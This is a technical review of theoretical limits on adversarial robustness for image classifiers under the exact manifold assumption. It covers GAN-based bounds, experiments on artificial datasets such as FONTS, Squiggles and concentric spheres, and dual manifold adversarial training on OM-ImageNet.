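Any upper limit on in-distribution robustness is also a limit on unconstrained robustness. Since pixel-space attacks usually get by with much smaller changes, one might hope to prove a much lower limit for them. A second theorem shows that this is impossible for classifiers in general. Put Invert-and-Classify, the closest-output defence that Jang and colleagues studied, in front of any classifier f. The combined classifier agrees with f on every real image, and

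$$r_{\text{unc}}(x)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,r_{\text{in}}(x).$$

To prove the bound, suppose an attacker changes the answer by moving x a distance s to x′. Because x is itself an output, the output closest to x′ is at most s from x′, and therefore at most 2s from x. This closest output is a real image with a different answer, so it is at least r_in(x) from x. That means 2s is at least r_in(x), so s is at least half of r_in(x).

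The proof uses the exact manifold assumption when it takes x to be an output of the generator. If x instead lies a distance ρ from the generator's range, the same steps guarantee a robustness of only r_in/2 − ρ, with r_in measured at the output closest to x. A reconstruction error of half the in-distribution robustness is therefore enough to remove the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the search always finds the closest output, which practical defences of this kind can't ensure.

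A third theorem concerns single changes that alter the answers of two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share κ of images, and no class is too large, then for at least 83% − 2κ of images some change of length 2L alters both answers. Two classifiers with error rates of 2.5% each disagree on at most 5% of images, which leaves 73%. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that this explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The theorem shows that shared changes exist, but an attack on one network might still find a different change.

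### If the generator is only close

The fourth theorem drops the requirement that the generator be exact. It measures the mismatch by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move generated images to turn their distribution into the real one. Call this distance Δ, and let μ be the distribution of real images. If ω is concave, then

$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim\mu} r_{\text{unc}}(x)\ \le\ \omega\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\frac{e^{-a_i^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}-a_i\,\Phi(-a_i)\Big]\right)+\Delta.$$

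With a Lipschitz generator, the average is at most 0.80L + Δ for two equal classes and at most 0.47L + Δ for ten. For K ≥ 5 equal classes, Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler version that replaces the sum with log(4π log K)/√(2 log K). This version is much looser, giving 1.57L + Δ for ten classes.

The proof pairs every real image with a generated one so that the average distance between them is Δ. If the classifier labels the two differently, moving to the generated image is enough. Otherwise the attacker moves to the generated image and from there to the nearest image with a different label, and the distances of the two moves add up.

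The one-grey-level sensor noise from the previous section adds at most 1.74 to Δ, which is under 1% of the length of a picture of that size with a root mean square of one half. Producing the wrong proportions of each kind of picture adds far more. If cats and dogs are equally common, correcting the generator that produces cats 99 times in 100 means moving 49% of the probability from cat pictures to dog pictures. For photographs, researchers know the real distribution only through samples, so the true Δ is uncertain.

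### The limits and the classifiers of 2018

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limits on robustness with the measured robustness of trained networks on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, they trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with 100 latent dimensions. The generated images needed no labels because robustness depends only on whether the classifier's answer changes. Each robustness figure below is the size of change that is enough to alter the answer for a quarter of images, divided by the typical length of a latent code or an image.

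| Data and classifier | Error rate | Change in the code | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, theoretical limit | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, theoretical limit | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
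| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with standard adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The classifiers' robustness is below the limit by a factor of 2.4 to 6.4 in latent space, and their in-distribution robustness is below it by a factor of 11 to 21 in picture space. Most of the additional gap in picture space presumably comes from the smoothness step, which treats the generator as if it were about as steep everywhere as at its steepest points.

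The limits in picture space are estimates. Fawzi and colleagues sampled 100 codes and used gradient ascent to search around each for the largest change in the picture. This search can miss the true maximum, which makes the limit too low. The attack can also miss the shortest change, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Both errors would make the gap between the limit and the measured robustness look smaller than it is.

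On SVHN, in-distribution robustness is 8.5 times unconstrained robustness for LeNet but only 2.2 times for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues connect this with the factor of 2 in their second theorem and suggest that more complex classifiers come closer to that factor. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this pattern, since the ratio is 21 for VGG and about 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet. Adversarial training lowers the ratio to about 4, mostly by making unconstrained robustness ten times as large.

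### The argument run backwards

The theorem holds for any function that assigns labels to pictures, including a person's judgement. If images came from a generator with L much smaller than √d after rescaling, small changes would alter people's answers on most images too, for any task without a dominant class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can't produce natural images. They add that 100 latent dimensions lead to no contradiction, because the theorem's limits on robustness are still large at that size.

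The premise that small changes don't fool people is less secure than it sounds. Fawzi and colleagues point to an experiment with images that fooled human vision. Their bound also limits the length of a change, which doesn't determine how visible it is. For example, blacking out a square of 20 by 20 pixels could hide a closed eye, and might well change a person's answer about whether the eyes are open. Besides, the nearby picture that gets a new answer is itself a real image, and the new answer may be right. The theorem implies that most images have a close neighbour that people would put in another class, which is strange but doesn't mean that people are making a mistake.

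The argument depends less on high dimension than its wording suggests. If a generator is given 1,000 extra code entries that it ignores, the set of pictures stays the same. Rescaling the pictures to match the longer codes increases L by the same factor. The ratio of L to the typical length of a picture is what matters, and even that depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding the same brightness to every output can make the pictures longer, and the limit smaller relative to their length, without changing any distance between them.

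Of the theorem's premises, smoothness seems the most likely to fail. The theorem can be read as setting a minimum for the generator's steepness, L. Suppose there are two equal classes and half of all images lie at least D from the nearest image of the other class. Then L must be at least 1.5D. If the classes lie far apart, the generator must be steep, which raises the limit on robustness.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a related trade-off for GANs and VAEs. If the data have several well-separated peaks, a generator with a small Lipschitz constant can't match their distribution closely. In their experiments, diffusion models didn't share this limitation. Yet developers often limit the constant because doing so stabilizes training. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*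 (2022) cites SAGAN and BigGAN, two large GANs whose generators use spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

The backwards argument excludes only generators that are both exact and smooth enough for 2L to be small. It is not evidence against the exact manifold assumption itself, which also allows very steep generators, such as the one built from interleaved digits.

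### Limits from one generator per class

Generators can stay smooth even when the classes are far apart if each class has its own generator. Fawzi and colleagues' proof does not apply then, because it needs short steps from the codes of one class to those of another. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof that stays within each class.

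They count an attack as successful only if the changed picture gets a wrong label, and they enlarge the set of codes that the classifier already gets wrong. A perfect classifier has no such set and escapes the theorem. Otherwise, if class i makes up a share pᵢ of images and has error rate eᵢ, and its generator has steepness Lᵢ, the share of images with a wrongly labelled picture within ε is at least

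$$\sum_{i}p_i\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(e_i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{L_i}\right)-\tau.$$

The small number τ allows for codes around which the generator is steeper than Lᵢ. If every class has an error rate of 5% and ε equals the steepness, at least 26% of images are vulnerable (ignoring τ), so accuracy under attack can't exceed 74%. Zhang and colleagues define "intrinsic robustness" as the best accuracy under attack that any classifier with at least a given error rate could reach.

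To estimate steepness, they drew 1,000 codes, sampled 2,000 neighbours of each within a distance of 0.5, and recorded the largest ratio of change in the picture to change in the code. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimate was 7.8 for the generator of 3s, 10.3 for the generator of 4s, and 27.01 for a single generator of all digits. They acknowledge that this method underestimates the true value, because random neighbours in 100 dimensions rarely lie in the steepest direction.

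Zhang and colleagues report that with a steepness of 27.01, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues guarantees nothing for changes shorter than 3. This is true of the simplified formula, but the full formula, with ten equal classes, still guarantees that a change of length 3 can alter the answer on at least 18% of images.

They then trained classifiers on generated images and attacked them. On BigGAN pictures of ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the best classifier kept 49.1% accuracy under changes of length 2 and 27.8% under changes of length 3, against theoretical limits of 81.8% and 80.0%. On generated digits with changes of length 3, the best classifier reached 58.9%, against a limit of 97.2%. These limits match the version of the theorem in which every class has at least the stated error rate, 15% for the ImageNet pictures and 1.5% for the digits. A higher, more realistic steepness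 would bring the limits even closer to 85% and 98.5%, the accuracy without any attack.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier claims that adversarial examples are inevitable don't apply to real image distributions. Their results support only the weaker claim that this kind of proof doesn't show adversarial examples are inevitable for these GANs, because a high upper limit on robustness doesn't guarantee that a classifier can reach it.

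A second experiment tries to narrow the gap by estimating a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. In principle, one could correct all of a trained classifier's errors off the manifold without changing its answers on it. Its accuracy under unrestricted attacks would then equal its accuracy under attacks confined to the manifold. The in-distribution robustness of any trained classifier is therefore a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness for its error rate. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues searched for codes whose pictures stayed within ε of the original and were misclassified. In-distribution robustness was much higher than unconstrained robustness and closer to the theoretical limit, especially on the ImageNet pictures. The researchers warn that the search is difficult and can get stuck at a bad starting code, and that every adversarial example it misses inflates the estimated lower bound.

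### A manifold without a generator

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, centers on the difference between a failure that exists and one that an attack can find. Huang assumes that the data lie on a compact smooth manifold with a probability distribution spread over it, and does not require a generator. Two separate circles satisfy this assumption, whereas a continuous generator would need a bridge between them. In another respect, the assumption is stricter than M = M̄, because the manifold must have tangent directions and the same dimension everywhere.

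For each point x of the manifold, Huang defines an escape energy φ(x), the size of the smallest change that brings x to the decision boundary under a chosen type of attack. The path to the boundary may leave the manifold. The vulnerable mass at budget b is the share of data with φ(x) ≤ b. Raising the budget slightly, from b to b + t, adds mass in proportion to a power of t that depends on the local geometry. The exponent is 1 at an ordinary boundary crossing, and 2 if the newly vulnerable region grows outward from a set with two dimensions fewer than the manifold and φ rises linearly away from that set. Robust accuracy at a single radius therefore doesn't determine how fast accuracy falls just beyond it.

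A real attack has no access to φ, so it follows a direction it can compute, such as the gradient of a loss. Huang compares this direction with the one in which the remaining escape energy falls fastest. If a path reaches the boundary and meets the paper's regularity conditions, the total change is at most φ(x) multiplied by a factor that grows with the angle θ between the two directions. In the simplest case, with unit steepness and no wasted motion, the factor is 1/cos θ. The upper bound is then twice the minimum change at 60 degrees and nearly ten times the minimum at 84 degrees. A defence can therefore make an attack look weak by misdirecting the gradients it follows, without changing φ.

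Huang reports no experiments, and the results depend on twelve assumptions that nobody has verified for a trained network. The theory also gives no equivalent of the 2L limit, because a manifold without a generator has no L to calculate it from.

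## Experiments on artificial images with a known generator

Researchers can make the exact manifold assumption true by writing the generator themselves and using only its outputs as data. They then know every image's code and its correct label after an attack.

Stutz and colleagues generated pictures of letters for their FONTS dataset. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, drew curves that either cross themselves or don't for their Squiggles dataset. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered three-dimensional objects under simulated cameras and lights. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used points on two concentric spheres, a manifold with a simple formula, instead of images.

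| Data | Length of code | Dimensions of the manifold | Why the true label stays known |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | 6 numbers, plus a letter and a font | 6 | The attack can't change the letter |
| Squiggles | 1,200 numbers | At most 200 | A program recomputes it |
| Rendered objects | 21 to 54 numbers, plus an object | At most 54 | The attack can't change the object |
| Concentric spheres | 500 numbers, plus a choice of sphere | 499 | The attack can't change the sphere |

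The Squiggles manifold has fewer dimensions than its code because the program draws each curve from 100 points, and each point has two coordinates.

### Letters in a thousand fonts

Stutz and colleagues took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and made 112 versions of each, with random position, shear, scale and rotation. This gave 960,000 training images and 160,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their main experiments use 40,000 of the test images. They trained five classifier networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images.

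The attacker may change the six numbers that describe the transformation, but not the letter or the font. The manifold therefore consists of 10,000 six-dimensional sheets, one for each letter in each font. The generator does not have to produce images that connect the sheets, because letter and font are discrete entries in the code and the six numbers stay within fixed ranges.

The pixel-space attack could change every value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 76 of 255 brightness steps, far more than attacks on photographs usually allow. The limit on changes to the code was also 0.3, which is hard to interpret. If it is in the same units as the researchers' stated ranges, it allows a rotation of up to 17 degrees but hardly restricts position, which varies by only 0.2 in either direction.

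For each pixel-space adversarial example, the researchers searched for the closest image of the same letter in the same font, and they nearly always found the original. The distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a low and nearly constant loss along the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in a direction that leaves it.

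But the right angle is weak evidence for this explanation, because random noise would produce it too. For a six-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions, a random perturbation would move a point off the manifold by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The measurement shows that these adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that the attack is biased toward directions that leave it, since nearly every direction does.

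On-manifold adversarial examples also existed, though they were much harder to find. They looked like ordinary letters that had been slightly turned, shifted or slanted. With more training data, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of pixel-space attacks hardly changed, and against fully connected networks it stayed near 100%. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and with attacks that limit the length of the change instead of its largest entry.

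On-manifold adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered test images, most of all when there were few training images. Random changes to the code didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit came from choosing the most difficult versions of each letter. On-manifold training did not protect against pixel-space attacks. Standard adversarial training did, but it needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the accuracy of normal training.

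### What a learned generator costs

FONTS also allows a direct test of how replacing the exact generator with a learned approximation affects the results. Stutz and colleagues trained a VAE-GAN hybrid for each letter and repeated on-manifold adversarial training with these generators. Most of the benefit remained, although some of the attacked images, such as a misshapen A, were no longer on the true manifold. Both experiments used the same images and classifiers, so this comparison isolates the effect of the approximation much better than one between different datasets.

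This test still does not isolate the effect of exactness. The learned codes have ten entries, and changing them often altered the boldness or small details of a letter. The exact generator's attack kept the font fixed, so it could not make these changes. The VAE-GANs also presumably learned from the full training set. If so, a classifier trained on 250 letters had indirect access to many thousands more, and some of the benefit would come from this extra data.

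On real datasets the benefit shrank as the images became harder to generate. It was still substantial on EMNIST (handwritten characters), but small on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces). Most of the on-manifold adversarial faces looked unrealistic.

These datasets differ in many ways besides the quality of their generators, but another experiment suggests that the generators were the problem. The researchers trained classifiers on real EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST images under the most damaging shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, without using a learned generator. This restored the gain in accuracy on both datasets. So Fashion-MNIST classifiers can benefit from this kind of training, and a few changes known to preserve the label may be more useful than a poor model of the whole manifold.

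Replacing the separate generators with a single generator for all classes did more harm. The researchers reduced the code limit from 0.3 to 0.1, but attacks still turned some characters into others. On both FONTS and EMNIST, on-manifold adversarial training now gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training. On FONTS, losing the guarantee that attacks preserve the label therefore did more harm than losing exactness.

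### Curves with a recomputed label

Kindermans and Staats object to using separate manifolds for separate classes because this removes the true class border from the code space, so nobody can measure how close an image is to that border. In Squiggles, curves of both classes share one code space. Each code describes 300 waves whose sum traces a curve. A program calculates 100 points on the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any lines cross. It then shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point.

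After every attack on the latent code, the program recomputes the true label for the new image. The classifier's answer counts as an error only if it differs from this new label.

The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images without showing it any image twice. It reached 98.75% accuracy on images of 60 by 60 pixels, compared with 97.95% for a network trained on about 2 million images and 89.35% for one trained on about 33,000. The most effective attack on the code reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, but a pixel-space attack of length 0.15 reduced it to 12.86%. If spread evenly across the image, a change of that length moves each pixel by less than two-thirds of one step on a 255-step brightness scale.

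The 94.8% figure probably overstates the network's robustness. The attack pushes the network away from the original label without checking whether that label is still true. It can pass through images the network misclassifies and stop beyond the true class border, where the network's new answer is correct. This may be partly why accuracy rose again when the researchers allowed larger changes to the code. They also report the result for each radius separately. Counting an image as vulnerable if an attack at any of the nine radii succeeded would give a lower figure, though it would be surprising if this closed a gap of 82 percentage points.

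Kindermans and Staats also estimated how far each image was from the true class border, by attacking its code until the recomputed label changed. About 6% of ordinary test images were within 0.01875 of the border in code space, compared with 53% of images the network misclassified without an attack. On-manifold adversarial examples were typically closer to the border than ordinary images, but not as close as these errors. Many of the on-manifold examples also look ambiguous to people, which is why the paper's title calls such errors excusable. Pixel-space adversarial examples were about as far from the border as ordinary images, and the network's mistakes on many of them were obvious.

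In another experiment, Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to the training images, to inflate the manifold until it contained the pixel-space adversarial examples. Accuracy under the attack of length 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and they conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks.

That conclusion seems too strong. In 3,600 dimensions, noise of this strength nearly always has a length close to 4.8. Training would practically never include a noisy image within 0.15 of its clean original, so the attacked pictures belong to the inflated manifold only in the sense that the noise could produce them. The noise evidently made the network's outputs more stable around each image, which would help against small perturbations whatever their cause.

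Raising the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels affected the two kinds of robustness differently. The program draws the same curves from the same codes, so the manifold still has at most 200 dimensions, but pixel space has four times as many dimensions as before. Accuracy rose to 99.59% without an attack and to 98.62% under the most effective attack on the code, but networks trained without noise became more vulnerable to pixel-space attacks. Networks trained with noise reached 96.50% accuracy under a pixel-space attack of length 0.15 and 88.52% at length 0.30. The longer attack is the fairer comparison with the smaller images because it allows the same change per pixel.

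*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a similar effect on image datasets designed to isolate resolution. On one of them, VegSeed, the average squared change per pixel in attacks aiming for any wrong label fell from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000432 at 400. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks. In Squiggles, at least, the effect can't be due to a more complicated set of curves.

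### Errors on a sphere

On-manifold errors can occur even when no input is harder than the others, although Squiggles might suggest that they mostly affect difficult images. In the concentric spheres dataset, every point is equally far from the other class. Gilmer and colleagues generated each point by drawing 500 Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3. The classifier had to predict which sphere the point came from. Their attack followed the gradient but restored the vector's original length after each step, so the point stayed on its sphere and its true label never changed.

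A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in networks trained on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, though it might have missed some.

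They explain the short distances with the same kind of isoperimetric argument that Fawzi and colleagues use. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, then the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only increases it to 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks of three different designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to this limit. Given how often they were wrong, the networks were about as robust as any classifier could be on this data.

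The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, it learned a boundary that lay entirely between the spheres. With one million, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, so the boundary cut through one of the spheres in each of those directions.

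*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs far less data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart if its radius is 1.3. Linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one group and leaves the outer points isolated. The resulting classifier is nearly perfect, and it is robust because a small perturbation doesn't change this pattern. The networks' vulnerability thus comes from how they learn and is not an unavoidable result of the manifold.

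A network can be this accurate and still have errors close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues show that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴, because the length of the remaining part almost always reveals the length of the whole. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) constructs attacks on classifiers of this kind. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ones it ignores, keeping the total length at 1.3. The classifier then puts the point on the inner sphere.

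### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalization?

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", meaning good performance on new data. They correctly reason that an on-manifold adversarial example is a possible image, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake. But test error measures how likely the classifier is to get a random image wrong, while on-manifold robustness depends on how many images lie within the radius η of a mistake. A very rare set of mistakes can be close to almost every image, as on the spheres.

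Gilmer and colleagues started their ellipsoid network from a perfect solution and then trained it normally. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training had rewarded greater confidence on typical points and put little weight on the rare points where the decision boundary was moving into a sphere.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculate the difference exactly for a simple case. Both the true rule and the trained classifier divide the space with a flat boundary through the origin. An attack is "consistent" if it flips the classifier's answer without changing the score by which the true rule assigns labels. Suppose the data are Gaussian with d equally variable directions and a typical length of 1, and that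 the true labels contain no noise. If the classifier has error rate e, their formula reduces to

$$\Pr\big(\text{a consistent attack of length at most } \varepsilon \text{ exists}\big)=2\Phi\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sin(\pi e)\big)-1.$$

With an error rate of 1% and ε = 0.1, a tenth of the typical length, 5.6% of inputs are vulnerable in 500 dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph, 78% are vulnerable. All of these attacks are on-manifold because the data here fill the whole space.

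For a fixed number of dimensions, the formula gives more vulnerability when the error rate is higher. Stutz and colleagues saw this relationship when they varied the amount of training data and kept the generator fixed. Their attack changed only six numbers on FONTS, or ten with a learned generator. With so few dimensions, a rare error is much less likely to be close to nearly every image.

Even with the dimension fixed, equally accurate networks can differ greatly in robustness. Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate points drawn from two boxes that don't overlap, and kept only networks with more than 99% accuracy. They took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and retrained it with one part of the procedure changed at a time. With newly drawn training points, their search found an error within the correct box for only 8% of starting points. With different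 random initial weights, it found one for 99%.

On-manifold adversarial training also failed in one of their experiments. In 100 dimensions, they added 20,000 adversarial examples to 100,000 training points and retrained the network, but the search still succeeded every time. Stutz and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training and measured the gain in ordinary accuracy, so the two results don't contradict each other.

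Experiments on rendered objects show that on-manifold errors don't require a manifold with hundreds of dimensions. Madan and colleagues rendered half a million images and searched for small changes of viewpoint or lighting that would make a classifier fail. For a ResNet-18, the search over camera settings succeeded on 71% of the images that the network had classified correctly, with an average change of 1.83% of the settings' range. The search over lighting succeeded on 42%. For a vision transformer, the camera search succeeded on 85%. The ResNet-18 was only about 75% accurate before any attack, which may explain why the search so often found errors near correctly classified images.

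More training data may well improve both test accuracy and on-manifold robustness, as in FONTS, but high test accuracy doesn't guarantee on-manifold robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relies on a weaker result from Stutz and colleagues, that on-manifold adversarial examples exist. Their existence shows that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, whether or not on-manifold robustness is the same as generalization.

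### From artificial images to photographs

Artificial images can show what follows when the assumption holds, but the answer depends on details that may be different for photographs.

Most of a FONTS or Squiggles image is an even background, so an attack that changes a single pixel there moves the image off the manifold. A photograph contains texture and sensor noise nearly everywhere, so the same change might produce another possible photograph. The labels also differ. A program can decide whether a curve crosses itself, but Kindermans and Staats note that many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have several reasonable labels. Their training set was also about 55 times as large as ImageNet. They expect that classifiers trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they point out that training with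 noise had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in earlier research.

The explanation from the spheres doesn't transfer easily either. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The networks on the spheres were about as robust as their error rates allowed, but on MNIST the errors could have been at least five times as far away. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a possible reason is that realistic image classes are strongly localized, while the proofs need data that spread out widely in many directions.

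## The ImageNet subset made to satisfy the assumption

Lin and colleagues wanted a dataset they could control like an artificial one, but with the varied textures of photographs. They collected photographs in ten categories, searched for the closest image a trained generator could produce to each one, and used the generated images as their data. On-Manifold ImageNet, or OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, and the code that generates each image is known.

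### Building the dataset

The photographs come from Mixed-10, a subset of ImageNet defined in a software library called robustness. The library's guide, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, lists the ten classes as dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, cat, truck, fruit, fungus and boat. Lin and colleagues didn't use all of ImageNet because the GANs of 2020 couldn't match its diversity.

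They cropped each photograph to a square, resized it to 256 by 256 pixels and trained StyleGAN, a GAN with two networks in its generator. A mapping network turns 512 Gaussian numbers z into a 512-number style code w, and a synthesis network g turns w into a picture. Training ran through 25 million images, or about 320 passes over Mixed-10's training set.

The next step was inversion. For each photograph x, gradient descent searched for the code

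$$w=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(g(w),x\big)+\|g(w)-x\|_1 .$$

The second term adds up the differences between pixel values. LPIPS compares a trained neural network's responses to the two pictures, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The researchers weighted the two terms, although the formula omits the weights.

The projected image g(w) then replaced the photograph and kept its label. That label is right only if the search preserved what makes the image a picture of a dog or a boat. The supplement includes originals next to their projections and an acknowledgment that some fine detail is lost, but no average reconstruction error.

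One of the four reviewers of Lin and colleagues' paper objected that the search may have no unique solution, so it was unclear why the manifold should count as exact. Lin and colleagues replied that the classifier trains on g(w) and never on x, so the manifold information is exact for its training images. This is correct, because g(w) is an output of the generator however poor the search result. It also means that exactness is easy to achieve. If the generator could produce only grey blurs, replacing every photograph with a grey blur would give a dataset that lies exactly on the manifold.

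### Which codes count

The preprint and the published paper describe different latent spaces. In the preprint, Lin and colleagues take w from W, the space of 512-number style codes. In the published version, they take it from the extended space W+, which has a separate 512-number code for each layer of the synthesis network. StyleGAN has two such layers at each of seven resolutions, doubling from 4 by 4 to 256 by 256, so a point in W+ has 14 codes, or 7,168 numbers. The result tables are the same in both versions, so presumably the experiments always used W+ and only the description changed.

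The two spaces define different manifolds. Pictures with codes in W form a set of at most 512 dimensions, while W+ allows up to 7,168. When StyleGAN generates a random picture, every layer receives the same code, so most of W+ consists of combinations that random sampling never produces. The researchers chose W+ because photographs are easier to fit there, and W+ can fit even pictures unrelated to the generator's training data.

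With StyleGAN's own Gaussian codes, the support of the generator's outputs contains only images made with the same code at every layer. Most projected images presumably lie outside that set, since the search could adjust each layer separately. The dataset therefore doesn't satisfy the 2020 definition for StyleGAN as it was trained. Drawing all 7,168 numbers from a Gaussian would solve this, because the support would then include everything g can output. But M would also have to include all of those outputs, some of which may not look like photographs.

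Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the manifold as the set of all g(w), so the assumption holds automatically. This guarantees that every image in the dataset lies on the manifold, but not that codes near an image's own code produce outputs that look like members of the dataset. An on-manifold attack draws its examples from those outputs.

A larger code space brings projected images closer to the photographs but restricts the attacker less. A W+ code still has only 3.6% as many entries as the image has pixel values.

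The choice of space also affects what the attack limit η allows. In the experiments, each code entry may change by up to 0.02. If all layers shared one code, the largest change would have a length of 0.45. With 14 separate codes, it is 1.69, and the attacker can also alter the layers that control fine texture without changing those that control overall shape.

### Training against one attack or both

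Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the projected images for 20 epochs. The pixel limit ε was 4/255 and the code limit η was 0.02. Attacks took 50 gradient steps during testing and five during training, except in one version of on-manifold training, which used a single step.

They also introduced dual manifold adversarial training, which adds the two inner problems together:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big\}.$$

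At every step, the algorithm makes two attacked versions of each picture, one by changing the pixels and one by changing the code, and trains the classifier on both. The test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Training | No attack | Pixel-space attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Standard adversarial | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| On-manifold, one-step attack | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
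| On-manifold, five-step attack | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Dual manifold | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Training against one attack gives little protection against the other. According to the researchers, on-manifold training fails against pixel attacks because it includes no pictures off the manifold. This fits the results of Stutz and colleagues on letters, where on-manifold training also left classifiers open to pixel-space attacks.

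Dual training kept nearly all the pixel-space robustness of standard adversarial training. The gap was 1.0 percentage point under the 50-step attack, and 2.1 points when a picture counted as robust only if it withstood all three pixel-space attacks tested. On-manifold accuracy was about a quarter lower with dual training than with five-step on-manifold training.

### Does the attack exploit the generator?

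The on-manifold attack reduced the normally trained classifier's accuracy on OM-ImageNet to 0.26%. On the artificial curves of Squiggles, the most effective attack on the code lowered a classifier's accuracy by only about four percentage points. The difference may be partly because the OM-ImageNet classifier was much less accurate before the attack. The OM-ImageNet manifold can also have many more dimensions, which can bring even rare errors close to most pictures.

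Another possible reason is that the attack produces bad pictures. A reviewer asked Lin and colleagues whether the attack on codes might partly be an attack on the generator g, exploiting strange behaviour that a classifier shouldn't have to withstand. The reviewer wondered whether the low curvature of g already prevented this. The researchers' reply didn't address the question.

The concern is more serious in W+, where the attacker can combine layer codes in ways that may never have occurred in the generator's training. A single StyleGAN also covers all ten classes, so only the small size of η prevents an attack from turning a cat into a dog. Asking people to label a sample of attacked pictures would show how often the label changes, but the paper reports no such test.

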